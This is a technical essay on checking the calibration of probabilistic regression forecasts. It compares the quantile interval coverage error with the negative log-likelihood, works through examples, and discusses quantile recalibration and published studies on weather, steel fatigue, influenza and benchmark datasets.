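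In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, Hamill (2001) showed that unreliable ensembles can produce flat rank histograms. Gneiting and colleagues adapted their last forecaster from that paper. *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, by Marzban, Wang and colleagues, describes Hamill's set-up as drawing observations from a standard normal distribution and forecasts from a mixture of normal distributions with other means and spreads. In the version by Gneiting and colleagues, a master forecaster assigns each prediction at random to one of three students. The first predicts a mean 0.5 too high, the second predicts a mean 0.5 too low, and the third predicts the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

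The two biased students together produce a U-shaped histogram, with 12.7% of outcomes in each outer interval. Hamill warned that such biases can produce a U, as can too little spread. The third student's histogram has a hump that offsets the U almost exactly. Gneiting and colleagues show that the cumulative share of PIT values is off by at most 0.32 percentage points at any level. The QICE is 0.16%, and on 10,000 outcomes this error would raise the expected score only from the chance level of 0.24% to about 0.28%. However, the 90% intervals cover 86% of outcomes for the two biased students and 97% for the third.

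Choosing the sharpest of several calibrated models does not always avoid these faults. Gneiting and colleagues constructed a wrong forecast that has a uniform PIT and is sharper on average than the truth. As an example of this construction, suppose that half of the outcomes are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other half are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. For the first half, the model predicts an equal mixture of zero-mean normal distributions with standard deviations 1 and 0.5. For the second half, the standard deviations in the mixture are 0.5 and 0.25. The model's average variance is 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the true distributions, and its QICE is zero. Its 90% intervals cover 81% of outcomes in the first half and 99% in the second. Someone who picked the narrowest predictions among those with perfect coverage would choose this model over the correct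 one. Gneiting and colleagues therefore consider probabilistic calibration alone too weak a constraint for choosing the sharpest forecast.

A QICE of zero shows that the PIT is uniform over all inputs together, at the resolution of ten intervals, but it shows nothing about any single input. It also allows large errors within groups of inputs. A group that makes up a tenth of the inputs can have all of its outcomes in one interval if the other inputs fill the remaining nine evenly. Similarly, 90% intervals can have perfect overall coverage and miss every outcome in such a group if they contain every outcome outside it.

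### The hierarchy of calibration

Stronger kinds of calibration pool the outcomes less. Gneiting and Resin order these kinds by how the evaluator groups predictions before comparing them with outcomes. Auto-calibration, the strongest kind, groups inputs that have the same predictive distribution, and the outcomes in each group must follow that distribution. Quantile calibration groups inputs by one predicted quantile. For example, among all inputs with a predicted 90th percentile of 12, the 90th percentile of the outcomes must be 12. Threshold calibration groups inputs by the predicted probability that the outcome is at most some value t, and the outcomes in each group must be at most t with that frequency. Quantile and threshold calibration are equivalent if the model uses at most countably many predictive distributions and these are continuous and strictly increasing over a common range.

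Two weaker kinds of calibration do not group the inputs. Probabilistic calibration requires a uniform PIT, and marginal calibration requires the average predicted cumulative distribution to match the distribution of all outcomes. Under the same conditions, auto-calibration implies quantile and threshold calibration, and these imply both of the weaker kinds. The reverse implications do not hold in general. With only two possible outcomes, such as rain or no rain, probabilistic calibration is equivalent to auto-calibration.

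One of their examples satisfies both weak conditions but fails the stronger ones. The outcome lies between 0 and 3, and the model spreads its probability evenly within each of the intervals 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3. It makes three different predictions equally often, and each differs from the true probabilities.

| Prediction | Predicted probability of 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 | True probability of 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 |
|---|---|---|
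| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Averaged over the three predictions, both the predicted and the true probability of each interval are one third, so the model is marginally calibrated. The PIT is at most 0.25 for 25% of outcomes under A, 10% under B and 40% under C, which average 25%. It is at most 0.5 for 50% of outcomes under each prediction, and at most 0.75 for 60%, 90% and 75%, which average 75%. The cumulative share rises linearly between these levels, so the PIT is uniform and QICE is zero. But under A, the model assigns a probability of 62.5% to an outcome of at most 1.5, when the true probability is 55%. Under B, it assigns 50% to the middle interval, where 80% of outcomes land. Grouping the outcomes by prediction would reveal both errors.

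The table shows which kinds of calibration this model and two earlier forecasts satisfy. The kind in the first row, a match with the conditional distribution, is not in Gneiting and Resin's hierarchy.

| Kind of calibration | Ignores x | Unfocused | Predictions A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at every input | No | No | No |
| Auto-calibration | Yes | No | No |
| Quantile and threshold calibration | Yes | No | No |
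| Probabilistic calibration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marginal calibration | Yes | No | Yes |

The forecast that ignores x is auto-calibrated, because it always predicts the same distribution and the outcomes as a whole follow that distribution. Gneiting and Resin, in keeping with Dawid's principle, define calibration using only the forecast and the outcome, so their definition does not account for how much the forecaster could have learned from x. Someone who sees only an auto-calibrated forecast can use it without adjustment, but someone who also knows x can still do much better. The calibration hierarchy therefore needs a supplementary measure that rewards the use of information.

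Grouping can also make a correct model look wrong. Gneiting and Resin note that the correct forecast in the running example fails a variance calibration check that groups inputs by predicted variance and compares each group's predicted variance with the variance of its outcomes. The correct forecast always predicts a variance of 1, so all inputs fall into one group, where the outcomes have a variance of 2 because their means differ. The evaluator should instead compare the predicted variance with the average squared error around the predicted mean, which is 1.

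### Coverage at each input in simulations

Simulated data make it possible to compute coverage at a single input. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) uses simulations to test two common methods. The bootstrap trains 50 networks on resampled data, and dropout runs one network 100 times with random parts switched off. Both methods treat the disagreement between the predictions as uncertainty about the true curve, and add a constant variance for the noise in the outcomes.

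The true curve was (2x − 1)³, with x uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The experiment used 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points. Pointwise coverage at each test input was the probability that an outcome would fall inside the interval, calculated from the known curve and noise and averaged over the 100 repetitions. The final measure was the average squared difference between this pointwise coverage and the target.

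In the most informative experiment, the standard deviation of the noise was 0.1 + x², rising from 0.1 in the middle to 0.35 at the edges, but both methods assumed it was constant. The target coverage was 90%.

| Method | Average coverage on test sets | Average squared error of pointwise coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.86 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | 0.83 | 0.005 |

The bootstrap had better overall coverage than dropout but more than twice the pointwise error. This squared error is the square of the overall shortfall plus the variance of the coverage across inputs. For the bootstrap, the shortfall of 4 points accounts for only 0.0016 of the 0.011, so its coverage varied across inputs with a standard deviation of about 10 points. For dropout, the shortfall of 7 points accounts for nearly all of the error, so its intervals were too narrow by a similar amount everywhere. Widening all the intervals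 (a simple form of recalibration) would largely correct dropout's shortfall, but it would not correct the bootstrap's uneven coverage.

In another experiment, coverage also favoured dropout for the wrong reason. The noise was constant, but the 250 training inputs came from a distribution with two peaks, so few were near x = 0. The 80% prediction intervals covered 83.1% of test outcomes for dropout and 86.8% for the bootstrap. Sluijterman and colleagues also looked at the confidence intervals, which are meant to contain the true curve and should widen where data are scarce. The bootstrap's intervals widened near x = 0, but dropout's narrowed. Test outcomes provide little evidence of this, since few of them fall in that region and most of their scatter is noise.

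These examples have a single input variable, so Sluijterman and colleagues also built a simulation from the Boston housing data. They fitted one random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the prices and a second to the first one's squared errors, then generated new prices for the real inputs using the two forests as the true mean and variance. The 80% intervals from both the bootstrap and dropout had overall coverage slightly above 80% in most repetitions, but they were clearly too wide or too narrow at almost every input. The average squared error in coverage was 0.034 for the bootstrap and 0.029 for dropout, so coverage at a typical input was off by 17 or 18 percentage points.

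Sluijterman and colleagues add that overall coverage is easy to adjust. With a one-dimensional output, one can reach almost any coverage on the training data by tuning the dropout rate and the noise variance. If the test data resemble the training data, coverage tuned this way will also be good on the test data. Good test coverage may therefore come from one well-chosen constant, even if the uncertainty estimates don't distinguish the inputs that are harder to predict.

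### Strong steel and weak intervals

Similar errors occur in engineering data. In *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, Boruah (2026) used a steel's composition and processing to predict how much repeated stress it can withstand. The dataset has 437 steels, with strengths from 225 to 1,190 megapascals (MPa). The basic method was split conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on held-out data and uses a high quantile of their sizes as the half-width of every interval. The target coverage was 90%, and the results are averages over 50 random splits of the data.

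Overall, the intervals covered 91.8% of test steels. Boruah divided the steels into four groups by predicted strength. Coverage was 97.9%, 97.4% and 96.6% in the three weaker groups but 75.8% in the strongest. About three quarters of all misses therefore occurred in the strongest quarter of the steels, where design margins are tightest.

The conformal intervals covered only 75.8% of the strongest group because they all had the same width, 98 MPa. Errors in that group averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 40.9 MPa, against 15.7 MPa in the other three groups combined. If the group's errors were normal, an interval of 49 MPa on either side would cover 77% of them, close to the observed coverage. A Gaussian process had the same problem, with coverage of 88.7% overall but only 73.9% in the strongest group, so the problem is not specific to the conformal method.

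The large differences in coverage between groups were also avoidable. When Boruah scaled each interval by a prediction of how large the error would be, coverage ranged from 87.2% to 94.0% across the groups, and the average width fell slightly, from 97.9 to 95.0 MPa. The two versions have nearly the same overall coverage (91.8% and 90.6%) and average width, so an engineer couldn't use either figure to decide which version to trust for strong steel.

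Each group in the test sets had only about 22 steels. Even with correct 90% intervals, coverage would vary by about 6 points from one group to the next, so a single split could easily hide or exaggerate the problem. Averaging over 50 splits makes the 14-point gap convincing for this dataset, though the splits share the same 437 steels.

### Errors inside the outer intervals

QICE can miss large errors in the tails because it doesn't depend on where outcomes fall within the outer intervals. Suppose a bank predicts that its daily loss, in suitable units, follows a standard normal distribution. The prediction is correct up to the 90th percentile, at 1.28. Above it, each true percentile exceeds 1.28 by three times as much as predicted. Every interval still contains exactly 10% of the losses, so QICE is zero. But 5.2% of losses exceed the predicted 99th percentile, instead of 1%, and 3.0% exceed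 the predicted 99.9th percentile, instead of 0.1%. The worst tenth of losses average 2.70, compared with a predicted 1.75.

Using 20 intervals would reveal part of the fault, because the top two would contain 2% and 8% of losses instead of 5% each. On 1,000 outcomes, the fault would raise the expected QICE from 0.55%, which chance alone would produce, to about 0.80%. Counting the losses above the predicted 99th percentile is simpler and shows the fault much more clearly, because there would be about 52 instead of the expected 10.

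Advice on the number of intervals mostly concerns noise. Gneiting and colleagues say that 10 or 20 bins generally seem adequate for a PIT histogram. *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (2020) chooses the number from the sample size, so that judging flatness by eye will usually lead to the same decision as a formal test. Such rules limit false alarms about correct forecasts, but they cannot ensure that the bins are narrow enough in the part of the distribution that matters to the user. For rare large losses, that part may contain a hundredth or a thousandth of the probability.

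### Subgroups and forecast horizons

Pooling forecast horizons can hide errors from both QICE and the probabilistic calibration error. Suppose that a model predicts tomorrow and next week equally often, and that the outcomes are normally distributed around the predicted mean with a standard deviation of 0.5 for tomorrow and 1.5 for next week. If the model predicts an equal mixture of these two distributions for both horizons, its QICE is zero, but its 90% intervals contain practically every outcome for tomorrow and only 80% of those for next week.

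In weather forecasting, reliability can vary as much between places as between forecast horizons. Marzban and colleagues examined 19 years of 48-hour forecasts of temperature and wind speed at 90 stations across the United States, and drew a rank histogram for each station. Reliability varied widely. Some stations had biased forecasts, some had too much or too little long-run variation, and at others the forecasts had a different distribution altogether. A single histogram for all 90 stations would have combined these faults. Dirkson and Buehner likewise compute their proposed diagnostics separately for each location and lead time.

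Even for a single quantile, a small overall coverage error may hide serious errors at individual inputs that happen to balance out, as Berkowitz, Altman and Loughin (2025) warn in *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals*. They compared several ways of tuning random forests on 1,080 simulated datasets with known true distributions. For the median, all the methods had very similar errors in overall coverage, but their squared coverage errors at individual inputs differed. These were typically lowest for generalized random forests, which use a different rule for splitting the data, and relatively high for forests tuned to minimise squared prediction error.

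### The case for checking it anyway

A correct model must still have a uniform PIT, so a QICE well above the chance level shows that the model is wrong somewhere. Many models fail even this weak test. In Boruah's comparison, intervals from an ensemble of 100 models covered only 65.0% of the steels, because they measured the disagreement between models and left out the scatter of the outcomes. Intervals from two models trained to predict quantiles directly covered 76.5%. Overall coverage was enough to rule out both methods, and Boruah did not examine their coverage by group.

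An evaluator can also run the check without knowing how the model works or assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Stronger checks require a choice of groups or some assumption about smoothness. Berkowitz and colleagues would prefer accurate quantiles at every input, but that is so difficult that they aim for accurate coverage on average.

Average coverage is enough for some decisions. If a model has a QICE of zero, a warehouse that stocks each of 1,000 products up to the model's predicted 90th percentile of demand will run out of about 100 of them. The warehouse can plan on that figure without knowing which products will run out, as long as a shortage costs about the same for every product. If the shortages are concentrated among the most profitable products, the warehouse will underestimate its losses.

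Checking coverage requires no assumptions except that the test data resemble the data on which people will use the model. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested ten methods on eight image datasets whose test data differed from the training data. In one, models trained to estimate the volume of a heart chamber from scans of contracted hearts were tested on scans of relaxed hearts, which hold more blood. All ten methods were well calibrated on comparable data without a shift, but every one became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets. One of the ten was conformal prediction, whose coverage guarantee holds only if the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

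## When coverage error and log-likelihood disagree

Two forecasts for the running example have nearly the same expected negative log-likelihood (NLL) but very different quantile interval coverage errors (QICE). The forecast with the right mean and a doubled standard deviation has an excess NLL of 0.318 and a QICE of 6.2%. The forecast that ignores x has an excess NLL of 0.347 and a QICE of zero. Someone with held-out data can see that the first forecast's intervals are too wide and shrink them without retraining the model, but no such adjustment helps the forecast that ignores x. Excess NLL includes both faults, but QICE responds only to faults that this kind of adjustment can repair.

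### Recalibrating the quantiles

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a general version of this adjustment, now known as quantile recalibration. It works on any trained model that outputs a cumulative distribution F for each input:

1. Set aside some rows that the model did not train on.
2. Compute the probability integral transform (PIT) of each held-out outcome.
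3. For each level p, find the share R(p) of these PIT values that are at most p.
4. For new inputs, replace the predicted cumulative probability F(y) with R(F(y)).

If only 80 of 100 held-out outcomes fall below their predicted 95th percentiles, the procedure relabels the predicted 95th percentile as the 80th. For the doubled-spread forecast, it correctly relabels the 73.9th percentile, at x + 1.28, as the 90th. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend fitting the relabeling function R by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting non-decreasing function. The same R applies to every input.

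Kuleshov and colleagues tested recalibration on eight small and medium-sized datasets, measuring calibration error as the sum of squared gaps between the levels and the observed cumulative shares. For a Bayesian neural network, recalibration lowered this error on all eight datasets, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it lowered the error on six and raised it slightly on two. Recalibration guarantees probabilistic calibration given enough independent held-out data, but Kuleshov and colleagues warn that calibration alone does not make a forecast useful.

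### Splitting the excess NLL

The effect of exact recalibration on the NLL follows from a change of variable. For a given input x, the true density of the PIT, πₓ(u), equals the true density of the outcome divided by the predicted density at the same point. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, use the fact that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the forecast equals the divergence of the PIT from uniform, ∫ πₓ ln πₓ du. The excess NLL is the average of this divergence over inputs.

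Now let π̄ be the density of the PIT pooled over all inputs, which is the average of the πₓ. Writing ln πₓ as ln π̄ + ln(πₓ/π̄) and averaging gives

excess NLL = ∫ π̄ ln π̄ du + averageₓ ∫ πₓ ln(πₓ/π̄) du.

The first term on the right is the divergence of the pooled PIT from uniform. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021) prove in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* that exact recalibration improves the expected log score by this amount, so if the pooled PIT is already uniform, recalibration does not improve the score.

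The last term is the mutual information between the input and the PIT, which measures how much the distribution of the PIT varies from one input to another. Recalibration cannot change this term, because it relabels PIT values in the same way for every input, and an invertible relabelling does not change the divergence between two distributions. The term is zero only if the PIT has the same distribution at essentially every input, in which case exact recalibration produces the correct forecast.

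The table splits the excess NLL of four forecasts for the running example.

| Forecast for input x | Excess NLL | Removed by recalibration | Remainder | QICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean x, standard deviation 2 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0 | 6.2% |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.500 | 0.153 | 0.347 | 3.3% |
| Mean 0, variance 2 | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 | 0 |
| Mean −x, variance 5 | 0.805 | 0 | 0.805 | 0 |

Recalibration turns the forecast with mean 0 and variance 1 into the forecast with mean 0 and variance 2. This reduces its QICE to zero but removes less than a third of its excess NLL. The forecast that reverses the direction of the relationship also has a QICE of zero, but its excess NLL is the highest of the four.

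Rumack and colleagues checked the identity on real forecasts by recalibrating 27 models that predict influenza in the United States, using nine seasons of stored forecasts. For predictions one to four weeks ahead, recalibration improved the average log score of almost every model by close to the improvement in the PIT's entropy, as the theory predicts. For predictions about the season as a whole, such as the week of its peak, about three quarters of the models improved.

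Rumack and colleagues also give an example of a remainder. Some influenza models predict too little change from week to week, so their PIT values are too high before the peak and too low after it. These errors partly cancel when pooled over the season, and a single map cannot correct them. The researchers therefore built a separate map for each week of the season, using forecasts made within three weeks of it in other years. A map that depends on the input in this way can recover part of the remainder.

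Wu and Griffin recalibrated forecasts of nine exchange rates and US inflation with a map that changes over time. Recalibration made the PIT more uniform, but accuracy improved mainly when the original forecasts were clearly miscalibrated. They show that the gain from any map is at most the divergence of the PIT from uniform, which is small when a forecast is already nearly calibrated. A badly estimated map can also make the forecast worse.

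### An upper limit on QICE

The split also limits how large QICE can be. With M intervals, QICE is 2/M times the total variation distance between the observed shares and equal shares. Grouping PIT values into intervals cannot increase this distance, so it is at most the distance between the pooled PIT and a uniform distribution. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. The divergence of the pooled PIT is at most the whole excess NLL, because the remainder is never negative. Therefore

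QICE ≤ (2/M) √(excess NLL / 2).

With ten intervals, QICE can be at most 0.141 times the square root of the excess NLL. An excess of 0.01 limits QICE to 1.4%, and an excess of 0.001 limits it to 0.45%. For the doubled-spread forecast, the limit is 8.0%, not far above the actual 6.2%. When the excess is above 1.62, the limit is useless because it exceeds 18%, the largest value QICE can take.

A model whose true NLL is nearly perfect must therefore have a low QICE. The reverse does not hold, since the forecasts with mean 0 and mean −x have a QICE of zero and a large excess NLL. The bound applies to the expected shares, so sampling noise raises QICE on a finite test set. A model with an excess NLL of 0.001 would have a QICE of about 0.8% on 1,000 outcomes.

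On real data nobody knows the excess NLL, but one can read the bound in the other direction. Recalibration can lower the NLL by at least M² × QICE² / 2, which for ten intervals is 50 × QICE². A QICE of 5% implies a possible gain of at least 0.125, and a QICE of 1% implies at least 0.005. (On small test sets, one would have to allow for chance before using this formula.)

These results require the NLL of the density that the model actually predicts, and the bound fails for the Gaussian NLL. When the outcomes have two peaks at −2 and 2, the single normal with the right mean and variance has the lowest possible Gaussian NLL but a QICE of 13.6%. The bound can also fail when the outcomes are normal. Suppose they are standard normal, and half of a model's samples lie very close to −1 and half very close to 1. The samples have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Gaussian NLL is 1.42, the same as for the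 correct forecast, and the computed excess is zero. The bound would then wrongly limit QICE to zero, when it is actually 12% because 68% of the outcomes fall in the two middle intervals, between the peaks.

### A few extreme outcomes

The two scores also respond differently to outliers. Suppose a model always predicts a standard normal distribution, which is right for 99% of outcomes, while the other 1% lie 20 standard deviations from the mean. Each outlier has an NLL of about 201, compared with an average of 1.42 for the rest, so the outliers raise the expected NLL by about 2.0, which is about six times the penalty for ignoring x in the running example.

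Moving 1% of the outcomes to other intervals changes QICE by at most 2/M × 1%, which is 0.2 percentage points for ten intervals. The change is the same whether those outcomes lie 3 or 300 standard deviations from the predicted mean. It would be hard to notice on 1,000 test outcomes, where even a perfect model has an average QICE of 0.76%.

In theory, exact recalibration could remove nearly all of this excess NLL, because the fault is the same for every input. In practice, double-precision arithmetic rounds the PIT of any outcome more than about 8.3 standard deviations above the mean to exactly 1. The held-out PIT values then contain no information about how far out those outcomes lie, so no map based on them can put density in the right place.

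The better response depends on what the outliers are. If they are faulty sensor readings, a few bad records will determine which of two models has the better NLL. If they are real floods or power surges, a model that gives them almost no probability is dangerous, and a nearly unchanged QICE would be misleading.

### Reversals in the 2022 results

Han and colleagues reported both scores for their diffusion model, CARD, and four older methods on ten benchmark datasets. In 35 of the 100 pairwise comparisons between methods on the same dataset, the method with the lower average NLL has the higher average QICE. Among the older methods, MC dropout has a lower NLL than PBP on eight of the ten datasets but a higher QICE on eight.

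Many of these reversals involve differences within the noise, but some do not. The table gives results for two datasets, including the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the predicted means. The Naval RMSE is multiplied by 100.

| Method | Naval RMSE | Naval NLL | Naval QICE | Wine RMSE | Wine NLL | Wine QICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBP | 0.41 | −3.97 | 4.06% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 2.22% |
| MC dropout | 0.08 | −4.45 | 12.50% | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.79% |
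| Deep Ensembles | 0.09 | −5.94 | 6.64% | 0.63 | 0.96 | 2.37% |
| GCDS | 0.14 | −5.06 | 5.76% | 0.66 | 6.52 | 3.13% |
| CARD | 0.02 | −7.54 | 0.80% | 0.63 | 0.92 | 3.39% |

On Naval, MC dropout's RMSE is about a fifth of PBP's. If a model predicts normal distributions with a constant variance, its lowest possible NLL is 1.42 + ln(RMSE), which is −4.08 for PBP and −5.71 for MC dropout. PBP's NLL is 0.11 above its minimum and MC dropout's is 1.26 above its minimum, so MC dropout's predicted spread must be badly wrong.

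Here QICE indicates whether the predicted spread was too wide or too narrow. If the errors are roughly normal, a spread 5.7 times the right size would add 1.26 to the NLL and give a QICE of 13.0%. A spread 0.44 times the right size would add the same amount but give a QICE of only 7.5%. The reported 12.5% therefore suggests that MC dropout's distributions were far too wide, about as wide as PBP's even though MC dropout's errors were a fifth of the size.

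Without recalibration, PBP's stated probabilities are closer to the truth. But recalibrating MC dropout would bring its NLL to about −5.7 and widen its lead over PBP from 0.5 to 1.6. MC dropout is therefore the better choice of the two for anyone who plans to recalibrate, even though PBP has the better QICE.

On Wine, CARD has the best NLL of the five methods and the worst QICE. Its NLL lead over MC dropout is only 0.01, about one standard error. The reversal is clearer against PBP, where CARD is better by 0.11 on NLL but worse by 1.17 percentage points on QICE, and both gaps are several times their standard errors. Part of this reversal may come from the data rather than the models, because the wine ratings are whole numbers, which distorts QICE much more than it affects a Gaussian NLL.

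GCDS has an average NLL of 6.52 on Wine, compared with at most 1.03 for the other methods, yet its QICE is slightly better than CARD's. The standard deviation of its NLL across the 20 splits is 21.86. An NLL near 1.5 on 19 splits and near 100 on the remaining one would produce both this standard deviation and the average. With 160 test outcomes per split, a single outcome about 180 predicted standard deviations from its predicted mean would raise a split's NLL to about 100. Such an outcome can occur when a generative model's samples for some input are almost identical. The QICE gap between GCDS and CARD is 0.26 points, with a standard error of about 0.2, so it provides little evidence that GCDS is better calibrated.

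### Does QICE generalise the NLL?

Han and colleagues conclude that QICE "can be viewed as a generalized version of negative log-likelihood" for judging how well a model fits. They reason that both scores summarise samples from the predictive distribution, and that QICE does not assume a normal shape. QICE does detect errors in shape that the Gaussian NLL misses.

But a generalisation of the NLL should agree with it when the Gaussian assumption holds. In the running example, every distribution is normal, so the Gaussian NLL is the full NLL. It is much worse for the forecast with mean −x than for the correct one, while QICE is the same for both. The Naval results have the same cause, since the accuracy of the mean affects the NLL directly but affects QICE only if the model's predicted uncertainty doesn't match its errors.

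QICE is a coarse measure of one part of the excess NLL, the part due to the pooled PIT not being uniform. It uses absolute gaps over ten intervals instead of a KL divergence, and it does not measure the rest of the excess NLL. For models whose predicted means are about equally good, the rest may be similar, and QICE and NLL should then mostly agree, but this is not guaranteed.

### Recalibration on 57 datasets

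In theory, exact recalibration never raises the NLL. Dheur and Ben Taieb tested recalibration in practice on 57 tabular datasets with 135 to 50,000 rows, comparing it with methods that penalize miscalibration during training. They trained neural networks on 65% of each dataset and kept 15% for recalibration.

Recalibration after training gave significantly better calibration than the training penalties. Its effect on the NLL depended on the map fitted to the held-out PIT values. Joining the values with straight lines significantly raised the NLL, while a smooth map improved calibration without raising the NLL much. For networks that output mixtures of normal distributions, recalibration also gave a higher continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than the penalties did, partly because Dheur and Ben Taieb limited the penalties' increase in CRPS to 10% on validation data.

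The straight-line map raises the NLL on average even when the model is already perfect and its PIT values are uniform. With n held-out values, the map assigns a probability of 1/(n + 1) to each gap between neighbouring values, whatever the gap's width. The widths vary at random, and new outcomes land most often in the wide gaps, where the map has lowered the density. The average increase in NLL is 1 − γ ≈ 0.42, where γ is Euler's constant. More held-out data does not reduce this increase, because the map's density stays equally jagged. In the running example, the increase is larger than the one from ignoring x.

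The same map does little harm to coverage. With n held-out outcomes, it leaves a QICE of about 0.24/√n, or 0.76% for 1,000, the same as the chance level for a test set of that size. Recalibration would therefore seem nearly harmless if a study reported only QICE, but would seem to ruin a perfect model if it reported only the NLL.

Dheur and Ben Taieb also show that quantile recalibration, with a small change to the map, is a special case of conformal prediction. With 99 held-out outcomes, the recalibrated 90th percentile then exceeds a new outcome with 90% probability, averaged over possible held-out sets. They suggest that this guarantee explains why recalibration after training calibrates better than the penalties. The guarantee applies only to coverage, not to the density between the quantiles.

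*Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2024) builds recalibration into training. At each step, the method recalibrates the predictions on the current batch and minimises the NLL of the result, which equals the NLL of the original prediction plus the entropy of its PIT. This entropy is zero for a uniform PIT and negative otherwise, so the network can be miscalibrated as long as recalibration corrects it. In the paper's illustrations, the network's own NLL on validation data was higher than that of an ordinarily trained network, but the NLL of the recalibrated prediction was lower.

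The final model, after one more recalibration on held-out data, had a lower NLL than the ordinarily trained model on most of the 57 datasets. It was about as well calibrated as the other recalibrated models, and the CRPS did not differ significantly. The ordinary model was also trained on the held-out rows, so the comparison accounts for the training data lost by setting them aside.

Gains were largest when the network predicted a single normal distribution, which is often the wrong shape. When it predicted a mixture of ten normals, the NLL advantage over ordinary training was no longer significant. Given how the excess NLL splits, a possible reason is that a flexible network should leave less of its error in the pooled PIT, where a recalibration map can remove it. Recalibration can also aim for more than a uniform PIT. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*,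 for example, aims for good calibration with only a very small loss on the base model's training objective.

### Calibration measures that contradict one another

In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five networks on 16 real datasets, computed 13 measures for each, and ranked the datasets from best to worst on every measure. The measures fell into two main groups. The first contained the NLL, the CRPS and other proper scores, along with the RMSE and the average predicted spread, all of which ranked the datasets in similar orders. The second contained measures that compare coverage with its target at several levels. Some measures in one group partly reversed the rankings given by measures in the other. The study did not include QICE, but the second group contains closely related measures, such as the calibration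 error of Kuleshov and colleagues.

The reversed rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare datasets rather than models. The NLL depends on the outcome's units and noise. For example, measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres adds 4.6 to the NLL but doesn't change coverage. So a dataset can rank badly on the NLL and well on coverage even if the model is correct.

Wibbeke and colleagues' recalibration experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. They applied four recalibration methods to every real dataset and counted a change in a measure only if it exceeded 3%. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse. The proper scores often barely changed, while the coverage measures changed a lot in both directions. Their main warning is that a researcher could therefore present the same recalibration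 as a success or a failure by choosing the measure.

The 3% threshold partly explains why the proper scores barely changed. If a normal forecast in the running example has a standard deviation 10% too small, its NLL rises by 0.012, or 0.8%, which is too little to count as a change. Its QICE rises from zero to 1.0%. For small errors in spread, the NLL rises with the square of the error, whereas QICE rises in proportion to it. Wibbeke and colleagues introduced the same 10% error into simulated forecasts, and the coverage measures almost always registered it while the proper scores generally did not.

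The NLL was more reliable for other simulated faults. When they made the means and spreads too large for some inputs and too small for others, the coverage measures wrongly improved on about half of the datasets, while the NLL usually worsened. They recommend the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which groups test points by predicted spread. They also advise against trusting any of these measures on fewer than 500 to 1,000 outcomes.

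When Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9, all the proper scores except the NLL tended to improve. They count these improvements as mistaken, but some may be real. They had simulated each predicted mean by adding noise to the true outcome, so the predictions were too variable to begin with, and shrinking a noisy prediction can bring it closer to the outcome.

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, reached a different conclusion. They compared the calibration error of Kuleshov and colleagues with the NLL and two measures of how well predicted uncertainty tracks the size of the errors. On simulated test sets of 8 to 65,536 points, the calibration error stabilized with the least data. They also prefer it because its best value is zero, while the best possible NLL is usually unknown.

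Their own results include two clear disagreements between the measures. In one simulation, the training data had a gap that the test data filled. An ensemble had a calibration error of 0.015 and an NLL of 36.4, while an energy-based model, which learns an unnormalised density, had 0.030 and 31.2. The true distribution scored 0.0001 and −1.59, so both models failed on both measures, but the ensemble was worse on NLL and the energy-based model was worse on calibration error.

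In the other case, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the pairs of camera images a network used to estimate depth. The average error grew from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels and the NLL more than doubled, yet the calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.17. They attribute the rising NLL to a training objective that produces blurred predictions. If the distributions were too wide on clean images, larger errors would have matched their width better, and coverage would have improved because the predictions got worse.

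### Heavy tails

The strongest practical argument for coverage comes from data in which large errors are common. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, examined 33 datasets of predicted material properties and divided each error by its predicted standard deviation to get a z-score. If the predictions are calibrated, the squared z-scores should average 1, and the NLL depends on the same squares. In many of the datasets the z-scores had heavy tails, so a few extreme values dominated the average and made its confidence interval unreliable.

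Pernot found that the z-scores nearly always followed a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution when its degrees of freedom are low. With 4 or fewer degrees of freedom, the squared z-score has infinite variance, so the usual standard error of a Gaussian NLL is meaningless. The number of outcomes inside an interval follows a binomial distribution if the outcomes are independent, so its uncertainty is known however heavy the tails are.

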